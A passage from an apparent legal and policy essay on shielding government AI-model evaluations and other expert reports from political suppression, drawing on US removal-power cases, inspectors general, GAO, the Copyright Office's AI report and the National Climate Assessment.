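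The most powerful version of the regulator can block Model K's release. Because that is a binding order against a private company, for-cause protection for its leaders would almost certainly fail. Congress could still create such a regulator, but the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

Congress may therefore have to choose between protecting scientists from dismissal and giving them the power to demand access to AI models. It could reduce this problem by dividing the work between two bodies. An institute whose scientists are protected from dismissal would test the models and report the results, and a regulator under the president's control would obtain the models and decide whether to restrict them.

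The institute's report could inform the regulator but should not bind it. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court considered a law that required the president to make budget cuts of the size set in a report by the comptroller general, the head of Congress's audit body. The Court held that the comptroller general was exercising executive power, even though he only wrote a report. A law that banned any model the institute rated as dangerous could fail for the same reason.

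Giving an institute strong powers is also risky because its protection against dismissals may not hold. When the Court finds a for-cause rule unconstitutional, it usually strikes out the rule and leaves the rest of the agency intact. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, worried that Congress may have given commissions their broad powers only because it expected them to be independent, and that the president now controls those powers. The same could happen to an AI regulator, and a hostile president could then approve or block models through people he can fire. Congress could reduce that risk by writing into the law that the regulator's powers end if the protection is struck down.

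### Inferior officers and career staff

The scientists who would test Model K rank below the institute's head, and different rules apply to them. Some might be inferior officers, who have limited authority and work under a more senior official. In 1886 the Court allowed Congress to protect inferior officers from dismissal if a department head had appointed them. *Slaughter* neither overruled nor reaffirmed that case. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, called the ruling's language on subordinates "extraordinarily broad" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

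One appeals court has since upheld a different form of protection. By law, the leaders of the US Agency for Global Media cannot fire the director of Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster, unless a separate advisory board approves. They tried to fire the director without that approval, and in November 2026 Judge Pillard (2026) wrote for the court in *Abramowitz v. Lake* that the requirement is constitutional. Congress could try a similar rule for an AI institute's chief scientist, but it would help only while the approving board was itself independent, and the Supreme Court could still disagree with the appeals court.

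Most evaluators would be ordinary career employees. Before dismissing one, an agency must normally give notice, state its reasons and let the employee reply. An employee who is dismissed can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal workers. People still on probation, as most of the American institute's staff were in early 2025, have far weaker rights.

The administration has argued that the president's constitutional power overrides these rules, and has fired some career staff on that basis. The board accepted a version of the argument when it ruled that two immigration judges were inferior officers whom the president could remove at will. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reports that the full federal appeals court agreed to review that ruling. The hearing had not yet taken place as of September 2026, according to *Career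 Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (Candela, 2026), a post for a group that supports the fired employees.

Lower courts have been more sympathetic to employees. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported on December 4 that another such lawsuit could go ahead. In October, Wagner had reported a stronger ruling, in which Judge Jesse Furman held that firings of this kind violated both civil-service law and the separation of powers. These are trial-court decisions, and higher courts may reverse them.

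The appeals board has also lost its independence. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a board member Trump had fired, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports. An evaluator who appeals may therefore be asking board members to overrule the president's officials even though the president can fire those members.

### Schedule Policy/Career

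A separate change, Schedule Policy/Career, removes some career staff from the usual dismissal rules. It covers employees whose work the president considers policy-influencing, and they cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if their agency fires them. Trump ordered the category's creation in January 2025, and the final rule took effect in March 2026. On June 3 the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) moved the first jobs into it.

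*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports more than 4,800 positions on the list, covering about 8,000 employees. The administration had originally estimated 50,000. Most of those affected are senior managers, but the list also includes epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The entry for NIST contains only four job descriptions, all for policy advisers rather than scientists who test models.

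The first list of policy-influencing jobs is short, but the president can add to it with another order, and an evaluation that "informs policy" is easy to describe as policy-influencing. Bednar thinks the administration kept the list short to win a favourable ruling before extending the category.

Several lawsuits are under way. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the exemption for political appointees, not career staff. The government has a serious reply. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* notes that Congress has given the president substantial authority over civil-service rules. The administration also has a practical argument. According to the June order, barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct. An institute that cannot dismiss careless evaluators will produce poor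 findings, so dismissal should be possible, but it can be made faster without abolishing outside appeals.

### What whistleblower law covers

An evaluator whose report is stuck in review indefinitely might turn to whistleblower law. US law protects federal employees who reveal lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress clarified that this protection can also cover revealing the censorship of research or technical information, if the employee reasonably believes the censorship involves or will cause one of those harms. A dispute over the wording of a summary would probably not qualify. Employees generally have to take classified information to an authorised official, not a newspaper.

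The Office of Special Counsel is the main enforcer of the ban on retaliation against federal workers, but it no longer investigates retaliation against staff in Schedule Policy/Career. Those employees' own agencies will enforce the ban instead, according to the government's personnel agency, OPM (2026). An evaluator in that category might have to complain about a department head to the head's own subordinates.

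Staff may soon have another reason to keep quiet. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* that the administration plans to have all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information. Such an agreement cannot lawfully cancel whistleblower rights, but many people will not want to risk their careers to test that. Even a successful complaint may only reinstate the evaluator and leave the report unpublished.

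### Would protected experts escape democratic control?

Many people who don't want to hide findings still object to protecting the experts who produce them from dismissal. Voters cannot remove a commissioner with a seven-year term, so if the president cannot either, no elected official is clearly responsible for what the commissioner does. Roberts added in *Slaughter* that such commissions do not escape politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. Gorsuch doubted that neutral experts had ever run them. He pointed out that Humphrey seems to have owed his job more to party loyalty than to technical skill, and that expert policymaking almost always involves trade-offs between values.

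The objection is especially strong for AI. Testers choose which dangers to look for, how much computing power to give a model and which results to call alarming. They come from a small profession, and many have worked for the companies they now test. If investors and foreign governments treat an institute's report as a verdict, the testers may in effect decide a model's future without any formal power over it.

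The best reply is that elected leaders still make the decision after the testers report a finding. A president who believes Model K's benefits outweigh its dangers can allow its release whether or not the testers keep their jobs. Firing them gives voters no more control over that choice, but it makes it easier to hide evidence that the choice was reckless. That matters here because Roberts's own argument depends on voters knowing whom to blame.

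This reply is weaker for decisions about what to test, which are partly policy choices. A good law would let elected leaders set broad priorities and add questions, but would not let them punish anyone for the answers. It would keep incompetence and research fraud as grounds for dismissal, and stagger terms so that each president could appoint some of the board. The experts would still have some influence that voters could not easily check, which is reasonable if the body only supplies information but much harder to justify if it can ban a product.

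The American legal question in *Slaughter* is whether officials exercise executive power, and the distinction between findings and decisions does not settle it. An institute whose findings were always accurate could still lose its protection if it could also fine companies.

### Parliamentary systems

Countries with parliamentary governments generally have no equivalent of the *Slaughter* rule. In Britain, Parliament can give an official whatever protection it likes. Under a 2011 law, the finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to dismiss the leaders of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. Parliament could protect the leaders of the AI Security Institute in the same way, even if it also gave the institute power to demand models or block their release.

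Germany raised the democratic objection before the EU's highest court, arguing that its data-protection authorities had to remain under government supervision because officials must answer, through ministers, to parliament. The court disagreed in 2010, ruling that democracy allows public bodies outside the normal chain of command as long as the legislature can define their powers and courts can review what they do.

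A government with a secure parliamentary majority can usually change a law that protects experts from dismissal. Hungary's data-protection commissioner had a six-year term due to end in 2014. At the start of 2012, parliament replaced the office with a new authority, which ended the term early without a dismissal. The EU court ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law, but by then the commissioner had been out of office for more than two years.

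## Are watchdogs safer inside the executive or under the legislature?

Legislatures can also protect findings by creating watchdogs, offices that examine the government's work and report on it. The United States has some inside government departments and others under Congress, whose heads are harder for a president to remove. Trump dismissed the heads of 17 departmental watchdogs in one day in January 2025. He tried to dismiss a legislative-branch official that May, but the courts have so far kept that official in office. However, a watchdog under Congress can do little more than investigate and report, and Congress can shut it down.

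### How an inspector general works

The Inspector General Act of 1978 put inspectors general inside a dozen federal departments and agencies, and there are now more than 70. An inspector general audits spending, investigates misconduct, and reports to both the department head and Congress. In the large departments, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms them. The department head has general supervision over the inspector general but normally cannot stop an audit or investigation.

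An inspector general reports to both the department head and Congress, which makes bad news harder to suppress. Twice a year, the inspector general sends the head a report on the office's work. The head must pass it to Congress within 30 days, and may add comments but not change the text. If the inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must pass on the warning within seven days.

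Suppose the Model K report had sat in review at an American department for a year. The inspector general could collect the emails, interview the reviewers and tell Congress who was holding it up and why. But the office employs auditors and investigators, not AI evaluators, so it would be unlikely to rerun the trial and check whether the finding was right.

The Commerce Department, which houses the American AI centre, faced an inquiry of this kind after Hurricane Dorian in 2019. Trump had said the storm threatened Alabama, and local forecasters told the public that it did not. The department's weather agency then issued an unsigned statement disavowing the forecasters. In 2020 the department's inspector general reported that senior officials had pushed for the statement and rebuked forecasters for doing their jobs. The inspector general also complained that the department was delaying the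 report by claiming parts of it were confidential.

### The 2025 dismissals

The 1978 act let the president dismiss an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress what it was. In 2008 Congress began requiring 30 days' notice. When Trump gave notice in 2020 that he was dismissing the State Department's inspector general, he wrote little more than that he had lost confidence in him. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

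This notice-and-reasons rule is weaker than for-cause protection because it doesn't limit the reasons the president can give. It gives Congress a month to object and makes the president defend the dismissal. An inspector general could also use the month to finish a report.

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice or reasons the rule required. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House personnel office sent them two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* reports that the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

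Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she called the missing notice to Congress "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" and refused to reinstate them. To be reinstated, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a court could not make good later, for instance with money. Reyes found that they had not, because Trump could take them back, put them on leave, send Congress the proper notice and dismiss them again after 30 days.

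The remedy failed because Congress had entitled the inspectors general only to a month's delay before removal, so a court could give them back at most a month in the job. Congress had arguably lost more, since the notice and reasons were for its benefit. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors general, but Congress itself did not sue.

Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. *Slaughter* doesn't settle the case, because a notice requirement still lets a president dismiss whomever he likes. The government argues that even requiring notice interferes with his constitutional power. If the inspectors general win, they will probably get money and a formal ruling, a year and a half or more after they lost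 their jobs.

### What happened to their unfinished reports?

Little public evidence shows what happened to the audits under way at the 17 offices. Most of the auditors were career staff who kept their jobs, so the work did not have to stop, but someone else decided which inquiries to pursue and when to publish.

The clearest example is at the Education Department, where the acting inspector general, René Rocque, told Congress that officials were stonewalling an inquiry into the effects of staff cuts. Trump later replaced Rocque and the acting heads of two other inspector general offices. Government Executive does not report his reason, but notes that the law allows such a change if the replacement already works for an inspector general. A president can therefore choose someone more agreeable from the existing staff. He has a wider choice for permanent posts. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason,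 for example, as inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs after she had served as a senior adviser to its secretary.

The dismissal of Paul Martin, the foreign aid agency's inspector general, looked more like punishment for a finding. In February 2025, Martin's office warned that a funding freeze and staff cuts had put about $489 million of food aid at risk of spoilage or diversion. The White House dismissed him the next day without giving a reason. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but any other evaluator would notice it. The office had already published the warning, so firing Martin could not withdraw it.

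Published reports can also become harder to find. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funding from the council that supports inspectors general. Oversight.gov, the council's website for their public reports, went offline for a time.

### Congress's own auditor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work from outside the executive branch. Congress created it in 1921, and its head is the comptroller general. Its roughly 3,000 employees audit federal programmes, mostly because a congressional committee has asked them to or a law requires it.

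| | Inspector general of a large department | Comptroller general |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | The president | A commission of ten congressional leaders, who recommend at least three people |
| Who appoints | The president, with Senate approval | The president, with Senate approval |
| Length of term | No fixed term | 15 years, with no second term |
| Who can dismiss | The president, after notice and reasons | Congress |
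| Who chooses a stand-in | The president, from inspector general staff | The outgoing comptroller general, from GAO staff |

The ten leaders come from both parties and both houses, according to GAO's *U.S. Comptroller General*. The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, which outlasts any president, and so has no reason to please anyone to win reappointment. The president cannot remove the comptroller general alone. Congress can do so by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites a listed fault, such as neglect of duty, and the resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses to override a veto.

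The rule about stand-ins closes the gap that Trump used at the Education Department. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the government ethics advocacy group CREW, explains that the usual law on filling executive branch vacancies doesn't apply to GAO. When Gene Dodaro's term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, he chose his second-in-command, Orice Williams Brown, to stand in. She became acting head on December 30, after more than 30 years at GAO, according to GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026).

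Under her, GAO has kept publishing findings that the administration dislikes. Several concern impoundment, in which a president withholds money that Congress has told the government to spend. In September 2026 GAO found that Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million of spending without Congress's approval. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, responded by calling GAO "hyper partisan" (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The administration says GAO has no authority over the executive branch.

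Vought had already said that GAO "shouldn't exist" (Axios, *OMB director says Government Accountability Office "shouldn't exist"*, 2025). According to CREW, his office's top lawyer told one agency to disregard a GAO opinion, and also said the budget office would cooperate with GAO's inquiries only if they did not unduly interfere with the president's agenda. Anyone can still read GAO's findings on impoundment and check its legal reasoning, but the agencies involved can ignore the findings.

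GAO has a legal right to see agency records, so Congress could ask it to find out why the American AI centre stopped publishing some of its evaluations. If the Commerce Department refused to cooperate, GAO might struggle to force it. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which GAO's head, the comptroller general, sought records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The judge ruled that the comptroller general had not suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue.

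GAO's legal position on impoundment may be stronger. The 1974 budget law lets the comptroller general, who leads GAO, sue when a president withholds money, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that perhaps nobody else can sue under that law. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GAO has found repeated violations but has not sued over them. The comptroller general decides whether to sue, so the choice of who holds the job matters a great deal to the White House.

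### The fight over the next comptroller general

On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy to Vought at the budget office, to run GAO. GAO has repeatedly found fault with that office. If the Senate confirms Ueland before the end of the year, he could run GAO until 2041.

The commission of congressional leaders had not met to discuss candidates. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, scheduled a hearing before the White House had named anyone. Heckman (2026) reports in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* that members of Congress got 24 hours to suggest people. Democrats called the process a sham. Paul replied that they had known about the vacancy for months and that in the previous search each party had simply sent its own list.

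History partly supports Paul. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes the three earlier searches. In 1981 the commission voted for eight candidates, and President Ronald Reagan chose Charles Bowsher from among them. In the late 1990s the two parties could not agree and sent separate lists, but President Bill Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own. The parties also sent separate lists to President Barack Obama in 2010, though only after the commission had interviewed about 20 people over two years. Separate lists are therefore fairly normal, but skipping the interviews and discussion is new.

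The commission exists to find a comptroller general both parties can trust for 15 years, and speed is a poor reason to abandon that aim. Still, the case for moving faster is reasonable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress should prioritize the comptroller general nomination and reform GAO* notes that the last two vacancies each took about two years to fill, and an acting head may hesitate to start a major lawsuit. The 1980 law that set up the commission also doesn't expressly require the president to choose from its list.

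Ueland denied being a White House plant and promised to oversee the administration (Heckman and Newhouse, *'I'm not here as a plant'*, 2026). His promise of independence won over John Curtis, a Republican senator who had worried that Ueland was too partisan (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence,' Because He Promised*, 2026). Nobody can know in advance whether Ueland would keep that promise, but Bowsher and Walker were also presidential nominees, and GAO remained independent under both.

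The committee approved Ueland on December 1 by eight votes to seven, along party lines. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, then refused to let the Senate confirm Ueland in a single vote with other nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation vote*). Republican leaders left Ueland out of the group. According to *GAO Watchdog* (Anderson, 2026), they could still hold a separate vote on him, but they have little time before Democrats, who have promised a bipartisan search, take over the committee in the new Congress.

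As of December 5, one senator's use of Senate procedure had slowed the nomination more than the 1980 law had. GAO's protections work well against a president who wants to fire its head, but less well when the president and a Senate majority agree on a replacement. The position's long term would then protect that person from later presidents.

### Why Congress's watchdogs can report but not decide

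Two Supreme Court cases limit what a body under Congress can do. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, a case about election spending, congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members of the new Federal Election Commission. The Court held that members chosen this way could collect information and investigate, but could not write binding rules, sue people who broke the law or decide which candidates qualified for public money. The Constitution reserves that work for officials appointed by the president, a court or a department head.

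*Bowsher v. Synar*, the 1986 case about automatic budget cuts, applied a similar limit to GAO. Because Congress could remove the comptroller general, who heads GAO, the majority treated him as an agent of Congress who could not carry out a law by telling the president how much to cut. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought this unrealistic because Congress had never removed a comptroller general and would need a joint resolution to do so, which normally requires the president's agreement. In 1987 Congress gave the final calculation of the cuts to the White House budget office.

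Only Congress can dismiss GAO's head, which protects the agency from the president but also means that the Constitution forbids it to make binding decisions. A body under Congress could publish the Model K finding, explain it to legislators and criticise a department that ignored it, but could not order the developer to withdraw the model. Any plan to put an AI institute under Congress would have to accept this limit, which would seriously weaken a regulator but matter little to a body whose job is to produce findings.

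### The Copyright Office and its AI report

The US Copyright Office has both advisory and regulatory duties. It is part of the Library of Congress, and it advises Congress and helps the courts on copyright law (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, 2025). It also registers works and issues regulations. The librarian of Congress appoints its head, the register of copyrights.

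In 2023 the office began a study of AI and copyright that drew more than 10,000 public comments. The third part was about whether companies may train AI models on copyrighted books, pictures and music without permission. The answer depends largely on fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying. The office thought that training a model on such works for research could well be fair use, but that a commercial model that produces competing works has a weaker defence.

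The report also argued that AI could harm authors by flooding the market, even if no single output copied a particular book. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the courts have not clearly adopted this theory. Much of the report is legal opinion rather than a finding in the strict sense, so elected leaders could reasonably disagree with it and could have published a reply.

Trump fired the librarian, Carla Hayden, on May 8, 2025. The next day the office released a "pre-publication" version of the report in response to inquiries from Congress. On May 10 the White House personnel office emailed the register, Shira Perlmutter, to dismiss her with immediate effect. The administration named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian.

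Perlmutter's lawsuit alleges that Trump disagreed with the report. The order of events fits that claim, but Hayden's dismissal came before the release, so the report may not explain everything that happened that week. Perlmutter probably saved the report by releasing an unfinished version. If she had waited for the final text, her successor could have chosen not to publish it.

A trial judge refused to reinstate Perlmutter while the case continued. An appeals court reversed that decision two to one, calling the alleged conduct a "grave intrusion" into another branch's constitutional powers. According to Howe's *Supreme Court defers decision*, the government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend the appeals court's order. The justices waited until they had decided *Slaughter* and the Federal Reserve case, then refused the request on June 30, 2026, which left her in office. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS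 Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* reports that the justices said this was not a ruling on the merits.

The law was more clearly broken in the inspectors general's case than in Perlmutter's, but they still lost their jobs. Trump undoubtedly had the power to dismiss them, and could have corrected his mistake by notifying Congress and waiting a month. Perlmutter argues that he had no power over her post. In her view, the Library belongs to the legislative branch, so he could not appoint Blanche to run it, and Blanche could not validly dismiss her. The appeals court thought she was likely to win, and notifying Congress would not fix a lack of authority.

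Her position is still fragile. The government argues that she exercises executive power because she issues regulations and helps to enforce copyright law, and *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. She also has no for-cause protection, so a new librarian chosen by Trump and confirmed by the Senate could probably dismiss her lawfully.

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would change this arrangement. A bipartisan congressional commission would choose the librarian, who would lose control of the Copyright Office, and the president would appoint the register with the Senate's approval. Joe Mullin argues in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *copyright office* page that this would make the office more political. The bill could protect the librarian better while exposing the register to more pressure from the White House.

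In July 2026, 14 months after the early version of the report was released, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler still described formal publication as a possibility. The firm thought a final version would not bind judges but could persuade some of them. It is unclear whether any court has based a decision on the early version. In two 2025 cases, federal judges in California found that training on copyrighted works was fair use on the facts before them.

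By November 2026 the Justice Department had filed a statement in court supporting OpenAI's view of fair use, according to a former deputy director of the US patent office quoted in Copyhype (2026). Perlmutter kept her job and the report stayed public, but neither stopped the executive branch from arguing a position in court very different from the report's.

### When the legislature is the threat

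The Office of Technology Assessment was the closest thing Congress has had to its own AI institute. Congress created it in 1972 to explain new technologies to legislators. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. It wrote about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to nuclear war, and usually set out policy options without recommending one.

The Office of Technology Assessment's place under Congress protected it from the executive. In a 1984 paper, the office expressed doubt that President Reagan's planned missile shield could ever defend the whole population. Defence officials asked it to withdraw the paper, but it had outside experts review the work and then kept the paper in circulation. An author working inside the Pentagon might have had to withdraw it.

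Being under Congress did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment from a new majority. Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections and promised to cut Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, and its critics said it worked too slowly and duplicated what universities and other agencies could do. Some also thought it leaned towards the Democrats. A few Republicans, led by Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save it, but Congress stopped its funding and it closed in September 1995.

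The new majority didn't need to dismiss the director, dispute any study or repeal the 1972 act, which is still law. Universities and other outside groups kept copies of the studies, so people can still read them, but nobody has updated them. A 1995 assessment of computer security would be of little use to a legislator today, and an AI evaluation would become outdated much faster.

GAO could face the same danger. It took over some of this work and opened a larger science and technology team in 2019. In 2025 a House committee approved a bill to cut GAO's budget by about half, though the final law kept its funding flat.

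Even so, a hostile Congress usually has to work harder than a hostile president does. Closing the technology office took an election, votes in both houses and months of public argument, which gave the office's supporters time to make their case and save its reports. Trump removed 17 inspectors general with a few emails. Being under Congress adds the most protection when Congress and the president want different things. When one party controls both and dislikes the same findings, a watchdog under Congress may depend on a few members of that party, as GAO depended on Tillis.

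## What does a legal duty to publish secure?

A legislature can also protect the report itself by requiring the government to produce it on a schedule, no matter who is in charge. The best-tested American example is the law that requires the National Climate Assessment, a survey of how climate change affects the United States. In 2007 a court used that law to make a reluctant administration finish an overdue assessment. But the law requires only that the president and Congress receive the assessment, so it did not stop a later administration from dismissing the next edition's authors and removing all earlier editions from their official website.

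### What the 1990 Act requires

The Global Change Research Act of 1990, which the Senate passed by 100 votes to none, requires a White House council of science officials to "prepare and submit to the President and the Congress" a scientific assessment at least every four years. The assessment must discuss uncertainties, analyse the effects of global change on areas such as farming, energy and health, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

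The council delegates the work to the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates research across 15 agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) lists five editions, from 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–18 and 2023. Hundreds of experts write each one. Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) states that nobody told the fifth edition's authors which science to consider. President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, says in Borenstein's *Major climate change reports are removed from U.S. websites* (2025) that local officials used the 2014 edition to decide whether to raise roads or move hospital generators from basements to roofs.

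The first Trump administration criticised the assessments but still published the fourth edition, which is good evidence that the duty can work without a lawsuit.

No statute required a similar assessment of the country's nature and wildlife, which President Biden ordered in 2022. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and work reportedly stopped before the first draft came out. Researchers could still publish their findings privately, but the government no longer had a duty to finish the report, though the law still requires it to produce the climate assessment.

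### How a court enforced the deadline

President George W. Bush's administration missed the November 2004 deadline for the assessment and the July 2006 deadline for a research plan. Three environmental groups sued, and Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong of the federal district court for Northern California ruled in their favour in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007).

The administration argued that it had discretion over timing. Armstrong disagreed, because the Act sets the deadlines. She found it harder to decide whether the groups could sue. Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, which can include being denied information that a law entitles them to. The Act doesn't entitle the public to the assessment, so the groups could not claim that injury. The programme's guidelines had promised public drafts and a comment period, but they were not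 legally binding, so Armstrong could not enforce them.

The groups succeeded with a less direct argument. The Act requires officials to publish a summary of the research plan and invite comments on it. The assessment draws on research done under that plan, so Armstrong reasoned that without a plan, the groups had also lost an indirect say in the assessment. This is a rather weak basis for the public's ability to enforce the law, and other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

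Two members of Congress, John Kerry and Jay Inslee, also tried to join the case. Armstrong refused because the right to receive the assessment belongs to Congress as a whole, and neither chamber had authorised them to sue. She suggested that they ask Congress to let citizens sue and to give the public a right to the final text, but Congress has done neither.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the administration to publish a summary of the research plan by March 1, 2008, and the assessment by May 31, according to the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. In its final judgment, the court kept the power to enforce that order. The administration released an assessment in 2008, more than three years late, though the Congressional Research Service does not count it among the five editions.

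### Dismissed authors and deleted editions

The 1990 Act gives the programme no central budget. In 2022 its coordinating office had 25 contractors and three employees on loan from other agencies. The second Trump administration reportedly cancelled the contract in April 2025, which removed most of the people who organised the work. Later that month it dismissed about 400 volunteer authors working on the sixth edition. *White House dismisses authors of major climate report* (Hersher, 2025) quotes the dismissal email, which said the assessment's scope was "currently being reevaluated".

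None of this missed a deadline, because the fifth edition came out in November 2023 and the sixth isn't due until November 2027. *Suppressing the National Climate Assessment Is Illegal and Economically Unwise* (Howard and Arnell, 2025) argues that halting the work would break the law, and cites *Brennan*. But the assessment in that case was already overdue, and a judge could well find a lawsuit before November 2027 premature. In *Brennan*, the court set a deadline three and a half years after the original one. A similar delay would put the sixth edition in the spring of 2031, more than two years into the next presidential term.

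All five editions disappeared from the programme's website on June 30, 2025. The White House said that NASA would host them to comply with the law, and NASA confirmed this on July 3. NASA withdrew that commitment later that month. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration reverses its promise to publish key climate reports online* quotes a NASA spokeswoman as saying that the programme had "met its statutory requirements by presenting its reports to Congress".

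NASA was probably right about the 1990 Act. Armstrong had also found that it contains no provision for public disclosure of the assessment.

People can still read the reports. Copies remained in the library of NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, and the independent website Climate.us hosts a copy of the *Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Crimmins, 2023). *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) linked to the full text on another federal climate site. But the Act did not require any of these copies.

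Outside copies may also make it harder to sue over a deletion. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over climate and environmental pages that other agencies had removed. He found that the groups that sued could still get the underlying data and had not shown an injury (Clark, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit over feds’ climate data erasure*).

A lawsuit against the Agriculture Department, based on general laws about public information and agency conduct, was more successful. The department promised in May 2025 to restore its deleted pages, and NRDC's *Court Finalizes Settlement Requiring USDA to Release Critical Climate and Forest Data* reports that a later settlement made the release of data binding. There is no known lawsuit under the 1990 Act over the sixth assessment or the deleted editions.

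### An attempt to amend the fifth edition

The administration re-established the programme's office in July 2026 under Matthew Wielicki, whom Waldman (2026) calls a climate critic in *The administration has a new climate change office*. In September, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren asked the White House to remove him (*Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki*, 2026).

On August 25 the programme proposed an amendment to the fifth edition concerning the scenarios with the highest greenhouse gas emissions. Frazin (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* that, under the amendment, federal agencies should not treat the worst case as likely or even "policy-relevant".

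The proposal is right that these scenarios do not describe the expected future. Kopp (2026) agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, citing projections that give a 0.5% chance of trapped heat in 2100 exceeding the level in the scenarios. But he points out that the fifth edition already labels them "very high", and that people who design flood defences and financial stress tests routinely consider unlikely disasters. High-emission simulations also help scientists study the effects of 4°C of warming, which lower emissions could cause if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Kopp thinks these questions belong in the sixth assessment, with full peer review.

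The process for amending the fifth edition was much weaker than the one that produced it. The public had 15 days to comment on changes to a 2,000-page report, and the notice said nobody would respond to comments. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the proposal did not identify its authors or reviewers and showed no sign of peer review. No final version was known as of early December.

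The amendment would leave the original findings readable and checkable but discourage agencies from using some of them. The 1990 Act has no rule about changing an assessment after Congress has received it.

### The parts of a stronger duty

The 1990 Act had a good trigger and a clear deadline, but it was weak on almost everything that happens before and after delivery.

| Part of the duty | In the 1990 Act | A stronger version |
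|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The calendar | The same |
| Deadline | At least every four years | Also dates for appointing authors and releasing a draft |
| Who signs | No named person; a White House council submits it | A named official, with a list of authors and reviewers |
| Who receives it | The president and Congress | Also an archive outside the agency |
| Public access | No requirement | Release on the day Congress receives it |
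| How long it stays up | No rule | Permanently, with any corrections published separately |
| Who may sue | No rule | People and governments that need the report |
| What a court can order | No rule; general law lets a court compel an overdue report | Also the return of a deleted report and compliance with earlier dates |

A fixed date is a good trigger for a duty to publish because the duty then arises without anyone deciding that a report is ready. Some statistical agencies use fixed release dates for the same reason. A law that covered only "completed" evaluations would not have forced the release of the Model K report, the imaginary AI evaluation that a minister kept under review.

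Interim dates would matter most in a case like the sixth assessment. If the law had required a full team of authors throughout 2025 and a public draft in 2026, the dismissals could have led to a lawsuit within months. The coordinating office would also need its own budget, since a legal deadline does not provide money for staff.

If the law names the person who must sign the assessment, Congress can question that person and a court can order them to act. The 1990 Act assigned the assessment to a council working through a committee, and later presidents reorganised both. The duty survived those changes, but it was never the personal responsibility of a scientist who could say publicly that the work was behind schedule.

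A clause allowing citizens to sue would help, but not everyone could use it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court indicated that people denied information must show that its absence harmed them. A city that needs the assessment to design a sea wall would have a better case than a curious reader. The law could make such cases easier by naming states and cities as entitled to the report.

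A duty that covers sensitive work also needs an exception for classified material, which a hostile leader could try to stretch.

### What the 2022 repository law adds

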